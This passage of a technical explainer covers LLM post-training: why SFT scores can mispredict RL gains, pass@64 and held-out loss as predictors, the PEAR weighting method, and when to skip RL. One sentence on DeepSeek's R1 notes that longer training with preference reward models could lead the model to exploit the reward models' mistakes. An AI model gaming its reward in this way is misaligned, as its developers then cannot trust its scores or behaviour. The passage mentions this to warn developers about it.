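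The two studies have seemingly conflicting results about whether demonstrations must be good because their models began with different abilities. OLMo could already solve 22% of GSM8K problems in a single try, so it only needed the demonstrations to provide a format. The renamed arithmetic was unfamiliar to the Qwen model, so its demonstrations had to provide the methods as well.

### When a better SFT score misleads

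In the arithmetic experiment, the forward-only model was 10 points ahead of the mixed one after SFT but 37 points behind after RL. A developer who kept only the model with the best SFT score would have thrown away the one that could learn most from RL.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues found the same problem on ordinary mathematics in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They trained hundreds of models with SFT and RL, using more than a million GPU hours. In one set of experiments with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

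A higher score after SFT did not always lead to a higher score after RL. One cause was repeating the data too often. A Mistral model kept improving through four epochs of SFT, but training for more than two did not improve its score after RL. Another cause was selecting short solutions for SFT, which the model learned quickly but which left it worse after RL than a model trained on solutions of varied length. With a small Qwen3 model, SFT raised the initial score a lot but didn't improve the score after RL.

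Two other measurements predicted the result better. The first was the loss on demonstrations kept out of training. The second was pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 tries. The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the score after RL, with 1 meaning that both put the models in the same order:

| Measurement after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
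|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Held-out loss is useful for deciding how long to train on one dataset, but Kang and colleagues warn against using it to compare datasets, because some text is harder to predict. For comparing datasets, pass@64 had correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, compared with about 0.7 for the average score.

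To see why pass@64 helps, suppose one model solves the same 60% of problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first has the better average score, but its attempts at any one problem all have the same result, so RL can't improve it. The second produces both successes and failures on almost every problem, so RL might make it reliable on all of them.

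Too much SFT can make a model unlikely to try methods that RL could otherwise reinforce, because it pushes the model towards the one demonstrated answer. If a model uses an alternative method in 10% of attempts, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will use it. If further SFT cuts its use to 0.1%, that chance falls to 1.6%. The average score may not drop, because the demonstrated method works on most problems. But RL is then unlikely to reinforce the alternative on the problems where it works and the demonstrated method doesn't.

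This also helps explain why held-out loss can rise while the score improves. An overtrained model may give a very low probability to a good solution that it would have worded differently, even though its own solution is correct.

Two studies support the warning against too much SFT. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in software. RL did much worse without SFT, but starting RL after five epochs of SFT gave a score 9.1% lower than starting after three. *PriFT* (2026) found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which makes a model concentrate on answers it already favours, gave a better score than ordinary SFT but left less room for RL to improve the model.

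Loss of variety may not be the only problem. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) tried RL on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. RL collapsed when it began after 1 or 16 epochs, even though the model had scored higher after 16 epochs than after 8. The mismatch between the probabilities computed by the training software and those computed by the software that generated answers was also about five times as large after 16 epochs as after 8. Such a mismatch can make RL unstable, because RL then adjusts the model using the wrong probabilities.

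Pass@k is not always a reliable guide, either. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles and found that pass@k sometimes ranked them wrongly, even with many tries. They changed the SFT loss, whereas Kang and colleagues mainly varied the data and the number of epochs. The measure may therefore work best for comparing models trained with the same loss.

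Zhang and colleagues propose a method called PEAR, which gives less weight to parts of a demonstration that lead somewhere the model would rarely go. Leaving out some adjustments for stability, the weight of each token is

weight = p_model(rest of the answer) / p_source(rest of the answer)

where the source is the model that wrote the demonstration. If the source would continue in the demonstrated way 72% of the time and the model being trained would do so 36% of the time, the token gets a weight of 0.5.

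On one set of puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 15.0% after RL alone, 53.3% after SFT and RL, and 61.7% after PEAR and RL. On mathematics, PEAR raised the same model's average score after RL from 35% to 41%.

The largest improvement needs more cautious interpretation. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 14% on mathematics after SFT and RL without PEAR, and 39% with it. On AIME 2024, it scored 1% without PEAR and 14% with it, but DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for the model before any of this training. Unless different test settings explain the gap, SFT badly damaged the model and PEAR only limited the damage.

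For now, it seems sensible to save the model at several points during SFT, compare held-out loss and pass@64, and try a short RL run from the two or three most promising versions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, suggests moving to RL when the SFT loss stops falling. A flat loss is a good sign that the model has learned the format, but if the developer measures it only on training data, the model may already have had too much SFT.

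### When to stop after SFT

RL adds little if the model already succeeds almost every time. R1-Zero solved 98.1% of easy programming problems, and every later version solved at least 99.5%. The success rate rose much more on medium problems, from 59% to 83%, and on hard ones, from 17% to 34%.

A developer can check for this situation by sampling 16 answers to each of perhaps 200 held-out tasks, then recording the average success rate and the share of tasks with both successes and failures. Suppose a model that extracts invoice totals gets 198 invoices right every time and two wrong every time. RL could raise its score by at most one percentage point, and would have no successful answers to those two invoices to learn from. The developer would do better to read the two invoices, because the reference answer may be wrong or the total may be missing from the prompt. A reward based on a wrong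 reference answer would teach the model to make the same mistake.

It also makes little sense to start RL when the success rate is low and few tasks have mixed results, but in that case SFT hasn't done enough. The model may need better demonstrations, more information in the prompt or a reward with partial credit. RL is most promising when many tasks have mixed results. Even then, if the model won't be used often, it may be cheaper to sample several answers and pick the best, as SWE-Master's results suggest.

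Developers may also do better to stop after SFT if they have no reward they can trust. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it used preference-based reward models only in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage, because longer training with them could lead R1 to exploit the reward models' mistakes.

If these measurements leave any doubt, a short RL run can settle it. A full run can be expensive, and in the experiments by Kang and colleagues each took up to five days. The developer should compare the models before and after RL on many new tasks, because distinguishing a 98% success rate from 99% takes more than a thousand.

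Repeating the run with random rewards is also worthwhile, because if the real reward does no better, the model isn't learning from it. Clay and colleagues found that training with random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts improved a Qwen model that was already good at mathematics, apparently by strengthening answers it already tended to give. The same kind of training lowered an OLMo model's GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%.
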